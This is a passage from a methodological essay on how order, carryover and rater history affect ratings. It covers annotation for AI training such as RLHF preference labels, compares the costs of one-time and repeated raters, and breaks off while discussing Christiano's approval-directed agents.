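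The wording of instructions can reveal more than the researcher intends. McKenzie and Sher asked students to describe to a friend one gamble from a list, which had $0 as a possible outcome. When most of the other gambles offered only wins, 64% called this outcome "win $0", compared with 24% when the others included losses. So a rater who reads "win $0" can reasonably guess that the alternatives are mostly wins. The display can also affect a first judgment. Birnbaum and Rouvere expect people to call a five-inch circle large if they first see it on a six-inch square, but not if they first see it on a six-foot screen.

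Researchers often include an example item in the instructions, and it can affect a rating just as an earlier item in the study can. Suppose raters judge each essay against a comparison set of essays of quality 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. By the range-frequency formula with *w* = 0.5, an essay of quality 60 gets 5.5 out of 10 and an essay of quality 80 gets 10. If the instructions show an essay of quality 100 and raters add it to the set, these ratings fall to 4.3 and 7.6. The gap between the two essays shrinks from 4.5 points to 3.3, even though every rating is still a first judgment.

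People also compare items with what they know from their own lives. Birnbaum and Rouvere found that people who earned more than $52,000 rated the salaries in the lists lower than people who earned less. Of the 325 participants, 34 gave every salary the lowest rating, and some of them commented that nobody could live on so little. Another 14 gave every salary the highest rating, and some of them commented that the salaries were unbelievably high. Income wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between these people may have played a part. But no earlier item in the study could have caused such different reactions to the same list.

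A rater may also have taken part in similar studies. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (*Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, 2014) found that workers on this online platform were likely to take part in several related experiments. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (*Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, 2015) had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. Effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people who had switched conditions. Someone who judges plan A in one laboratory's study and then plan B in another's has seen A before B, even if she is a one-time rater in each study.

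Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of raters' experience with similar studies. Suppose newcomers rate A one point higher than B, while people who have done a similar study rate it only half a point higher. If 40% of raters have done one, the expected difference is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, however many people take part. *Watch out for the experienced study participant*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), relays advice to track people's earlier participation where possible, and to consider new materials and larger samples. Larger samples make a weakened effect easier to detect, but don't restore its original size.

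The day's events can have a similar influence. For example, raters who have just read about the failure of a project like plan A may give A a lower score. Most raters will have seen the same news, so recruiting more of them that day won't average out its effect. Spreading the study over several weeks would help, because the news would vary.

### What a first judgment can claim

Random assignment gives every item raters with the same mix of past experience, but the item itself can affect which of those experiences they compare it with. People who rate −2 and people who rate 2 know the same numbers, but only those who rate −2 have to think about negative ones.

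Suppose that plan A is ambitious and raters compare it with other ambitious plans, giving it a 5. Plan B is modest, and they give it a 6 because they compare it with other modest plans. If they had compared B with ambitious plans, they would have given it a 4. The difference between the first judgments then has two parts:

5 − 6 = (5 − 4) + (4 − 6) = 1 − 2

A is one point better than B when both are judged by the same standard, but raters judge B by an easier standard, which adds two points to its rating. The researcher sees only A's rating minus B's, which is −1, and concludes that people prefer B. That conclusion is wrong even though there is no carryover.

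It is hard to say how often this happens. Leong and colleagues note that the original pair, 9 and 221, seemed a plausible case until they tested it. Many items, such as two versions of the same plan, probably bring similar comparisons to mind, which makes a difference in first judgments easier to interpret. The risk is greater when the items belong to recognizably different categories.

Different comparison sets don't matter if the aim is to predict how people will rate something they come across alone. Guests at a cheap hotel may compare it with other cheap hotels, and a forecast of their reviews should reflect that. Average review scores are less useful to a traveller choosing between a cheap hotel with a 9 and an expensive one with an 8.

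A researcher who wants to compare items can give all raters the same background information, as Hsee did with the CD players. Or she can follow McKenzie and Sher and ask each person, after the rating, for an example of something that would score very low and something that would score very high. The question comes too late to affect the rating. If the raters of two items give similar examples, the items' average ratings are more likely to be comparable.

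## Order effects in the labelling of data for AI training

People who label data for AI systems are rarely one-time raters. An annotator often labels dozens of items in a sitting, so nearly all of her labels come after she has labelled other items in the same task.

Many of these labels are comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the one she prefers. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The logistic choice model converts the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted chance that people prefer one to the other. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far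 from its starting behaviour. A standard reward model's input is only the prompt and the answer, not what the annotator had read or judged beforehand.

### Early and late in a batch

Some of the clearest data on order comes from labels for tweets. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had about 900 Americans label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person got up to 50 tweets in one of five screen layouts, which the researchers assigned at random. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, then analysed the same labels by position in the batch. The table shows how often annotators used each label, followed by the estimated change in percentage points from the first tweet to the fiftieth:

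| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8%, −1.9 | 51.6%, −5.9 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6%, −1.5 | 58.8%, −5.3 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2%, −3.4 | 58.5%, −6.8 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5%, −1.5 | 54.4%, −0.8 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8%, −5.8 | 59.0%, −3.2 |

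Annotators were randomly assigned to layouts, so the differences between rows are good evidence that layout matters. In the last two rows, annotators went through the whole batch twice, once for each label. They used each label less often when it came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. They may have been tired by the second pass, or their first answers may have influenced their second.

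The layout also affected the models that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels. They trained a separate classifier on each layout's labels and tested every classifier on the same mixture of labels from all five layouts. Accuracy at detecting offensive language, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% depending on the training layout.

The evidence on position is weaker. Across all layouts, annotators were about 2.8 points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. All ten estimates in the table are declines, and five are statistically significant. But the researchers shuffled each batch only once, so all 15 people who labelled it saw the same order. If the nastier tweets happened to come early, annotators would apply both labels less often to later tweets even if order had no effect.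 All five layouts used the same tweets in the same positions, so they would all show this false decline.

The published standard errors are also about what one would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. People who label the same tweet tend to agree, so 15 labels of one tweet provide less information than 15 labels of different tweets. If labels of the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The overall decline in offensive labels would still be significant, but the decline in hate-speech labels wouldn't be.

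Beck and colleagues call the effects small and say they can't identify the cause. They suggest fatigue or boredom but acknowledge that a failure of randomization might explain the slopes. None of the five studies in Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), repeats the experiment with a separate order for each annotator.

### The item just before

Fatigue could cause a decline over a batch regardless of what the earlier tweets contained. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) looked for carryover in the scores given to machine translations from Spanish. The data were 12 sets of 100 translations, each scored by at least 15 online workers on a 100-point scale.

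After putting all the workers' scores on a common scale, Mathur and colleagues grouped translations by the quality of the one before. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one, which is assimilation. A worker who was in a generous mood for a few minutes could produce the same pattern without any carryover. But different workers' moods should mostly cancel out in an average, and the gap was still 0.12 when Mathur and colleagues averaged 15 workers. Everyone who scored a set saw the same order, so they all had the same preceding translation. (Good translations may also have followed one another by chance in these fixed orders, which would account for part of the gap.)

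The previous answer had the opposite effect in a task where workers judged which of two events in a text had happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, the odds of giving an answer were 43% lower if they had just given it than if they had just given the other one. They may have expected the answers to alternate more often than they actually did.

Mathur and colleagues didn't expect order effects to distort comparisons between whole translation systems much, because each system's translations appeared in random positions. They were more worried about the scores of individual translations, which developers use to train automatic scoring tools. Reward models similarly learn from individual comparisons.

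### What annotators learn before they start

An annotator's history also includes instructions and training. In an experiment described in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. A control group read standard instructions, while others read instructions meant to change their beliefs about what the car could do. The two kinds of instructions led to significantly different preferences. The researchers chose the pairs at random and shuffled them, so the videos and their order are unlikely to explain the difference.

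Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge in a particular way. Participants first learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short stretches of driving. One stretch might collect more points while the other is the better route to the destination, so someone who fully understands the scoring could reasonably prefer either.

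The researchers taught one group to compare stretches of play by the points collected and another to compare them by how far each fell short of the best possible play. A third group got no such training. Each group had only 10 people, but each person judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training moved choices significantly towards the method taught. In a separate experiment with about 40 people per group, showing the relevant number beside each stretch had a similar effect. Changing the wording of the question had less consistent effects.

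Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the training probably changed how people expressed their preferences more than what they valued. This matters because a learning algorithm has to assume whether people are comparing points or shortfalls from the best play when they choose. When people were trained to compare shortfalls, an algorithm that assumed they did so learned rewards that led to near-perfect play more often. Training people to count points didn't bring the same benefit, although their choices better fitted the assumption that they were counting points.

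Training can also tire people. When people trained on one game and then judged another, those who had learned to count points still did so, but the training had no detectable effect on those who had learned the harder method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning both the method and a new game had tired them.

### Asking the same question twice

Several recent studies of labels for chatbots have looked at whether people repeat their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly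 better. (Participants could also say that the answers were about the same. If switching to this option counted as a change, pure guessing would give less than 50% agreement.)

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two existing data sets. In one, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor and 0 to another wording of the same request. In the other data set, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This was one of 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the ratings were at least 15 points apart, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

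Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, but the more consistent half differed systematically from the rest, rating prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average.

The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 will rarely give two ratings that are far apart, so people who use the top of the scale may look consistent partly for that reason. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

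Some judgments are much steadier when the order changes. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. After a long delay, they rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the original. People may find it easier to judge similarity than to say which answer they prefer.

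A change of mind is not evidence of carryover. Suppose an annotator has an 80% chance of choosing answer A over answer B every time she sees them, whatever she has just read. If she compares them twice, she will make the same choice both times 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is the same rate as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but without carryover.

Stable answers don't rule out carryover. If plan C always comes before plan A, an annotator who learns about A's shortcut from C may give A the same low score in every session. Her ratings of A would look reliable even though seeing C first had lowered them all.

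In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people gave continuous feedback while an AI agent played a bowling game. The same person sometimes gave very different feedback to nearly identical play at different moments. The play just before may have affected the feedback, or the person's attention may have wandered.

To show carryover, a researcher would have to randomize what annotators see before a comparison and check whether their choices change. No published experiment seems to have done this for preference labels for chatbots. Researchers do shuffle the order of comparisons as a precaution. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, shuffled each participant's comparisons and never showed the same advertised product or company twice in a row. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), based on 4,200 judgments by 32 trained annotators, recommends that future studies add further measurements, including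 a delayed repeat and a survey of workload.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) tested for order effects in the feedback people give to correct an image model. In the first session, the simulated model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was identical for all groups, so a difference between their answers in it would suggest that the first session had influenced them. Researchers could test preference labels in a similar way by giving groups different comparisons first and the same ones afterwards.

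### A shift that more labels don't remove

Even without such an experiment, it is possible to work out what carryover would do to a reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suppose that a rater's choice depends on her state *s*, which includes her mood and attention. If *R*(*a* | *s*) is the score she would give answer *a* in that state, then:

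*p*ₛ(*a* over *b*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*R*(*a* | *s*) − *R*(*b* | *s*))))

The state isn't an input to the reward model, so the model is trained to match the mean of these probabilities over all the states in which people did the labelling. This weighted average can produce the same cycles as the one over random orders. Its weights depend on how often each state occurs, and so partly on the raters' working conditions.

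Suppose raters normally choose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time, but raters distressed by their work choose it 65% of the time. If distressed raters produce a fifth of the labels, the overall share is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%. In general, if a fraction *f* of labels come from raters in a state that changes the probability by *δ*, the overall share changes by *f* × *δ*, which here is 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points.

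As with the carryover gap, collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on the wrong value, here 53% instead of 50%. The shift would disappear only if other states moved choices by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also have similar states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine groups of 200 raters, with one label from each rater and a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group. The variance of the average is then 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times as large as with independent labels, so 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise but does not change the 3-point shift.

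Later training can amplify a small shift. A reward model that exactly fits a 53% preference for the comforting answer scores it ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, higher than the other answer. In the ideal case, training the chatbot on these scores multiplies its odds of giving the comforting answer instead of the other by *e*^(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds become 3.3 times as high. Checking the reward model against new labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same shift.

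Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distress could affect the labels, because people who compare chatbot answers may also label violent or abusive material for the same contractor, and because some of the prompts in the comparisons may themselves be upsetting. They predict that distressed raters would favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of the effect. Its values for *f*, *δ* and the correlation are illustrative. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers.

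Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to check whether preferences drift as a rater sees more distressing prompts, or after she has spent time on safety labelling. That requires records of who did which work and when, which public data sets usually lack. Their proposed pilot study would use 200 prompts and three versions of an open model to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but it couldn't show that raters' states had caused any difference in style.

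An annotator's labels can shift from one day to another. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators marked the examples they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of examples from 2026 in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. The annotator's rate stayed flat within each batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, so knowledge of the results may have affected the later labels, or the annotator may have been less patient on the second day.

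### What the usual precautions fix

Randomizing the order works best when every annotator gets a different order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend. The preceding item then adds noise to a translation's average score instead of pushing it in one direction. Random order also protects comparisons between kinds of item when an annotator becomes stricter or more lenient. The annotator whose rate jumped between batches was seeing all kinds of examples in random order, so the jump shouldn't have favoured one kind much over another. But the jump did change the overall rate, which shuffling can't correct.

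Using more raters reduces the effect of individual moods and lapses of attention. It reduces carryover in an item's average only if the raters see the items in different orders. In the translation data, where the raters saw the same order, going from one rater to 15 reduced the gap only from 0.18 to 0.12. Using more raters also doesn't remove a shift that many of them share, such as the one Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

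Shorter sessions limit how much distressing material a rater sees in one sitting and should reduce fatigue, but they may not reduce the influence of the preceding item. Among the more reliable translation workers, the link between one score and the next was about three times as strong in the first third of a set as in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think workers were still getting used to the scale early in the set. If so, replacing one long session with several short ones, each with a new rater, would produce more labels from the period when carryover is strongest, unless each session began with practice items.

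Logging the order lets researchers look for order effects afterwards, though it doesn't change any label. Beck and colleagues could study position only because the data set recorded it. They couldn't determine from the record whether a tweet's labels reflected its content or its place in the batch, because each tweet had only one place. A log is therefore much more useful when each annotator gets a separate random order. To study raters' states, researchers would also need a log of times, breaks and earlier assignments.

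*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to detect changes in annotators' standards over time, which none of these precautions measures directly. If annotators judge the same few items at intervals, a change in their average answer can reveal a shift in standards even when it affects everyone. The repeated items would need to follow the same mix of items each time, since otherwise the effect of different preceding items could be mistaken for a change in standards.

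## What each design costs

One-time raters avoid carryover within a study. The main reason to ask people more than once is that it usually takes fewer people and less money, though it also shows how individuals differ. But repeated judgments can introduce a bias that a bigger budget won't remove.

### How many more people first judgments require

In the "welfare" survey of 453 people, Liu and Zhang's pooled estimate had a standard error of 0.033 points, compared with 0.070 for their estimate from first answers alone. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the pooled estimate's precision with first answers alone would take (0.070/0.033)² = 4.5 times as many people, or about 2,000.

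We can work out a general formula. Let *N* people rate both A and B, half of them in each order. Let *v* be the variance of the ratings and *r* the correlation between a person's two ratings. First ratings come from two separate groups of *N*/2 people, so the estimated difference has variance 2*v*/(*N*/2) = 4*v*/*N*. Pooling instead averages the differences between each person's own two ratings. Each difference has variance 2*v*(1 − *r*), so their average has variance 2*v*(1 − *r*)/*N*. Dividing one by the other gives:

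people needed with first ratings ÷ people needed with pooled ratings = 2/(1 − *r*)

If the two ratings are unrelated, the ratio is 2, because each person supplies two ratings instead of one. It rises to 4 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 10 at 0.8, because each rater's general leniency cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. In the "welfare" survey the correlation was about 0.54, which gives a ratio of 4.4. The actual ratio is a little higher because second answers varied slightly less than first ones. Most surveys gain less. Across the 30 published outcomes that Liu and Zhang could check, the median correlation was about 0.27, which gives a ratio of 2.7.

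Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2014), in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments*, simulated experiments on whether workers produce more after a gift from their employer. They took realistic values for the variation in output from two field experiments. The table shows how many workers a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 10%:

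| | Between-subjects | Within-subject |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 182 | 30 |
| Two periods, twice the variance between workers | 302 | 34 |
| Six periods | 162 | Fewer than 20 |

Larger differences between workers hardly matter in the within-subject design, because each worker is compared with herself. Extra periods help little in the between-subjects design, because they average out a worker's good and bad days but don't make the two groups any more alike. Collecting more ratings from the same raters is therefore a poor way to make a between-subjects comparison more precise.

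Bellemare and colleagues warn against applying these numbers to other settings. They also found that 41 of 58 papers in two volumes of *Experimental Economics* used a between-subjects design. Those papers had a median of 43.5 participants per condition, compared with 50 in papers with a within-subject design, although between-subjects designs usually need more participants.

An earlier answer helps only if it predicts the later one. Diaz and Rossiter (2025), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, repeated three published political science experiments and asked some participants for their opinion both before and after. In two of the experiments, the earlier and later answers correlated at about 0.7, and asking twice gave roughly the same precision with half as many people. This matches theory, since adjusting for an earlier answer multiplies the required sample by 1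 − *r*², or 0.51. In the third, the researchers could ask only a loosely related question beforehand. The correlation was 0.28, and the standard error was about 15% larger than without the extra question, which Diaz and Rossiter attribute to chance in a small sample.

The comparison depends on effect size as well as precision, because repeated questions shrank effects by about a fifth on average in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues.

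### A budget for 100 items

Suppose a researcher wants 50 ratings of each of 100 items, or 5,000 ratings in all, and that recruiting and instructing a person costs $2 and collecting each rating costs $0.50. One-time raters would cost 5,000 × $2.50 = $12,500. Fifty raters who judge every item would cost 50 × $2 + 5,000 × $0.50 = $2,600.

The table adds some designs in between. Its last column shows how many independent ratings would estimate the average over all 100 items equally well, if any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.5:

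| Items per rater | Raters | Cost | First judgments per item | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $12,500 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | $7,500 | 25 | 3,333 |
| 5 | 1,000 | $4,500 | 10 | 1,667 |
| 10 | 500 | $3,500 | 5 | 909 |
| 20 | 250 | $3,000 | 2.5 | 476 |
| 100 | 50 | $2,600 | 0.5 | 99 |

Giving each rater ten items saves $9,000 of the possible $9,900, so there is little financial reason to make sessions much longer than that.

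The prices are invented but plausible for a task that takes some explaining. Diaz and Rossiter cite a price of about $1,333 for 1,000 people to take a five-minute survey on Prolific, and $1,600 for a six-minute one, or about 27 cents per person per minute. At this rate, $2 pays for seven and a half minutes of recruitment and instructions, and $0.50 pays for just under two minutes per rating. If the instructions took only one minute, one-time raters would cost about $3,800 and the 50 raters about $2,500. One-time raters are therefore expensive mainly when the instructions take much longer than the judgment. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of explanations of how neural networks work, used very quick judgments and paid online workers 6 cents for a task with 15 images, or 0.4 cents per rating. At such prices, even a short page of instructions would cost more than the rating.

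The best use of the money also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Every row of the table gives an equally precise estimate of one item's average rating, because 50 different people rate each item.

The 50 raters who judge everything estimate the difference between two items more precisely than one-time raters do, because each rater's leniency cancels out. If a rater's ratings of two items have a correlation of 0.5, one-time raters would need 100 ratings per item to match that precision, which would take 10,000 people and $25,000. When each rater gets ten items at random, only about one in eleven of the people who rate A also rate B. An analyst can still recover most of the precision by comparing each rating with the rater's own average, if raters differ mainly in general leniency.

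The 50 raters do much worse at estimating the average over all the items, such as how harmful people find a chatbot's answers overall. If they happen to be strict, all 5,000 ratings will be too low. Dividing the cost by the last column of the table gives the price of each effectively independent rating, which is $2.50 with one-time raters, $2.25 with two items per rater and $26 when 50 people judge everything. The best number of items per rater for estimating this average is √[(price of a rater ÷ price of a rating) × (1 − *r*)/*r*], which is two when the correlation *r* is 0.5 and four when it is 0.2.

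*The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (2022) covers a similar choice for studies that follow people over time, where a person's first measurement may cost several times as much as later ones. One combination of number of people and number of repeat measurements is best for a fixed budget. The same number of repeats also minimizes the cost of reaching a given statistical power.

When a study uses few raters, it may need more ratings than analysts realize. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated two AI models, one that matched human raters and one with 30% of its answers altered at random, and looked for the number of ratings needed to tell them apart reliably. On four of eight performance measures, 500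 ratings seemed to be enough when the simulation didn't account for the same people having rated a whole batch, but 2,500 were needed when it kept each batch's raters together. The researchers tested only certain numbers of ratings, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

Having few raters can also be a problem when comparing groups of items, because one rater may consistently favour one group. In comparisons of summarization systems with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that the chance of detecting a difference dropped sharply when only a few annotators supplied all the judgments.

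Researchers can sometimes collect both first judgments and repeated ones. Liu and Zhang generally recommend collecting a second answer even when its value is uncertain, because the first answers remain a valid experiment on their own. In the budget example, asking each of the 5,000 raters for a second rating would add $2,500, or 20%, to the cost, and the researcher would still have 50 first judgments of every item. The first answers remain valid only if people don't expect the second item, or if expecting it doesn't change how they judge the first.

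### What must hold for repeated judgments

List gives three assumptions that a within-subject experiment needs beyond those of a between-subjects experiment. Temporal stability rules out effects of the period itself, and causal transience rules out effects of treatments in other periods. The third assumption is a balanced panel, in which everyone stays until the end and the researcher observes every outcome. A rater who quits after 40 of 100 items breaks this assumption.

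List also distinguishes three kinds of within-subject design by how well they meet these assumptions. Causal transience is least plausible in overt designs such as Gneezy's experiment on lying, where participants who judged both the $250 lie and the $1,000 lie could see exactly what had changed.

An epochal design leaves a long gap between conditions. List's example is Rodemeier's study of carbon offsets. Rodemeier first observed what customers of an online grocery service would actually pay, then surveyed customers 10 to 11 months later. Willingness to pay was about €16 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the shop and about €200 in the survey. A change in attitudes could explain the difference, but so could the fact that only the shop involved real money. For privacy reasons, Rodemeier couldn't match the survey answers to earlier purchases, so it isn't clear whether the same people took part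 in both.

In a stealth design, people don't notice they are in an experiment. List sent men and women to bargain with the same dealers in a sports card market, a few hours apart. The dealers saw hundreds of customers a day, so one buyer was unlikely to change how they treated the next. The data showed no effect of order. List recommends this design whenever it is available.

It is rarely available for ratings, because raters know that they are rating. An examination board might come close by placing two versions of an essay far apart in a marker's ordinary pile. The marker would still judge each version after reading other essays, but the first version would be only one of many essays she had read before the second.

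### What repeated judgments show about individuals

List uses the first six card dealers to show what a comparison of group averages leaves out:

| Dealer | First buyer | Price for a man | Price for a woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | $105 | $125 | $20 |
| 2 | Man | $95 | $120 | $25 |
| 3 | Woman | $120 | $115 | −$5 |
| 4 | Woman | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 5 | Man | $110 | $130 | $20 |
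| 6 | Man | $130 | $130 | $0 |

If each dealer had met only the first buyer, the average price would have been $111.67 for men and $113.33 for women, a gap of $1.67. With both prices from every dealer, the gap is $10. The full table also shows that three dealers charged the woman at least $20 more, while the others charged her the same or slightly less. Separate groups of dealers, however large, could not have shown this, because each dealer would have quoted only one price.

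The missing quantity is the covariance between a person's two answers. The variance of individual differences is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Two separate groups supply the first two terms but not the third. The same limit applies to one-time raters, who can each give a first judgment of only one item.

Knowing who responds can help explain why they do. List found that the dealers who charged women more believed that men and women differed in how much they would pay, which suggests the dealers were seeking profit rather than acting out of hostility. A researcher who knew which raters preferred plan A could similarly ask what they saw in it.

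A single pair of answers is still weak evidence about one person. Haggling varies from one customer to the next, so a $5 difference may mean nothing, and even a $20 difference could be partly luck. Carryover can also distort raters' answers. If seeing B first makes A look better, some people will seem to prefer A only because they saw B first. Randomly assigning the order reveals such effects in averages, but it doesn't show what an individual would have said in the other order.

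### Costs outside the budget

Training is hard to combine with one-time raters because each rater would use it only once. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes an evaluation of AI systems that answer questions with cited sources. The US standards agency NIST trained every judge first, and each judge then worked through whole topics one at a time. An hour of training at the Prolific rate would cost $16 per person, or $800 for 50 raters and $80,000 for 5,000 one-time raters.

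One-time raters also have no chance to settle on a shared scale. One person's 6 may be another's 8, and with only one rating from each, an analyst can't tell whether a high rating reflects a lenient rater or a good item. Mathur and colleagues could put their translation workers' scores on a common scale only because each worker had scored many translations.

Some populations are too small to supply enough one-time raters. Diaz and Rossiter point out that survey companies often have few Black American respondents, so a researcher studying this group can't easily recruit more. Ho and Min add that when participants are scarce, separate groups may differ too much for a good comparison. One-time raters also can't be reused, so the next 100 items would take another 5,000 people.

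Long sessions have the opposite problem. At just under two minutes per rating, someone who judged all 100 items would be working for more than three hours, and her last judgments might be careless. Splitting the work over several days gives people time to rest but also more chances to leave. In the single-session experiments by Diaz and Rossiter, fewer than 1% of participants dropped out, even when extra questions made the survey about half as long again. In the experiment with three sessions over a week or so, the loss was 13% to 21%, depending on the design. (The highest figure includes 7% whom the researchers excluded because of missing answers.)

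Full counterbalancing is not feasible for 100 items, because it uses every possible order and *n* items have *n*! orders. Even a Williams square would need 100 raters, twice as many as the cheapest design in the budget needs.

Comparing items side by side takes many judgments too, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs and 100 make 4,950, so the 5,000 judgments in the budget would cover each pair of 100 items about once. Researchers can often leave some pairs out. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared paintings in sets of 50, using only 612 pairs per set. In a check with an AI model as the judge, the ranking from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all pairs. Human experts may be less consistent than the model and so need more pairs.

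People who see conditions together may also guess what the study is about and respond to that. Few of Lambdin and Shaffer's students guessed the hypothesis correctly, but the risk is probably greater when only one feature changes. In List's example, estimates of how strongly buyers react to a price change are nearly always larger when the same people see several prices than when each person sees only one.

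The table compares the main designs for 100 items, at the prices in the example:

| Design | What it estimates | What must be true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time raters | Average first judgment of each item | To compare items, raters must use the scale in the same way for each | $12,500 for 50 ratings per item; no comparisons within a person |
| One-time raters plus an unexpected second item | Average first judgments, and the effect of one earlier item | Raters don't anticipate the second item | $15,000 for 50 first and 50 second ratings per item |
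| Ten items per rater, random order | Average over short random histories | For differences in first judgments, average carryover must be the same for each item | $3,500; only five first judgments per item |
| All items, random order | Average over long random histories | The same condition as with ten items | $2,600; sessions of over three hours |
| All items, Williams square | Average with balanced positions and immediate predecessors | For differences in first judgments, earlier items must have additive effects that the analyst can estimate | $5,200 for 100 raters and 100 ratings per item |
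| All items, one fixed order | Average judgment after one particular history | To compare items, position and earlier items must have no effect | $2,600; no way to separate an item from its place |
| Pairs side by side | Preferences between items seen together | The comparison is relevant to how people will use or experience the items | $2,600 for about one judgment per pair |
| Random order with a model of the rater's state | Average judgment in each state | The state captures everything in the history that matters | $2,600 plus record-keeping; few ratings in rare states |

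## Which history should set the standard for an approval function

First judgments, averages over random orders and side-by-side comparisons can rank the same plans differently. A developer who wants an AI system to act on human approval therefore has to decide which of these measures to treat as approval.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by Paul Christiano, describes a person, Hugh, who oversees an AI agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings. The definition of approval can therefore assume that Hugh has much more time and help than he really does.

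In one version, Arthur asks a question-answering system, for every action, how good Hugh would say the action is on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. This wording specifies Hugh's knowledge and time, but not what he looked at beforehand or whether he has already rated the other actions. Read literally, each question is about a separate Hugh who considers one action, so every rating is a first judgment.

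Even then, Hugh needs something to compare the action with. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and all others a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano proposes that the ratings reflect what is at stake. If Hugh gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and a short detour 0.995, Arthur takes the detour. But to arrive at 0.995, Hugh has to think of both a safe crossing and a collapse, and what he thinks of depends partly on what he has just seen.

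To complete the definition, the developer has to give each history *h* a weight *q*(*h*):

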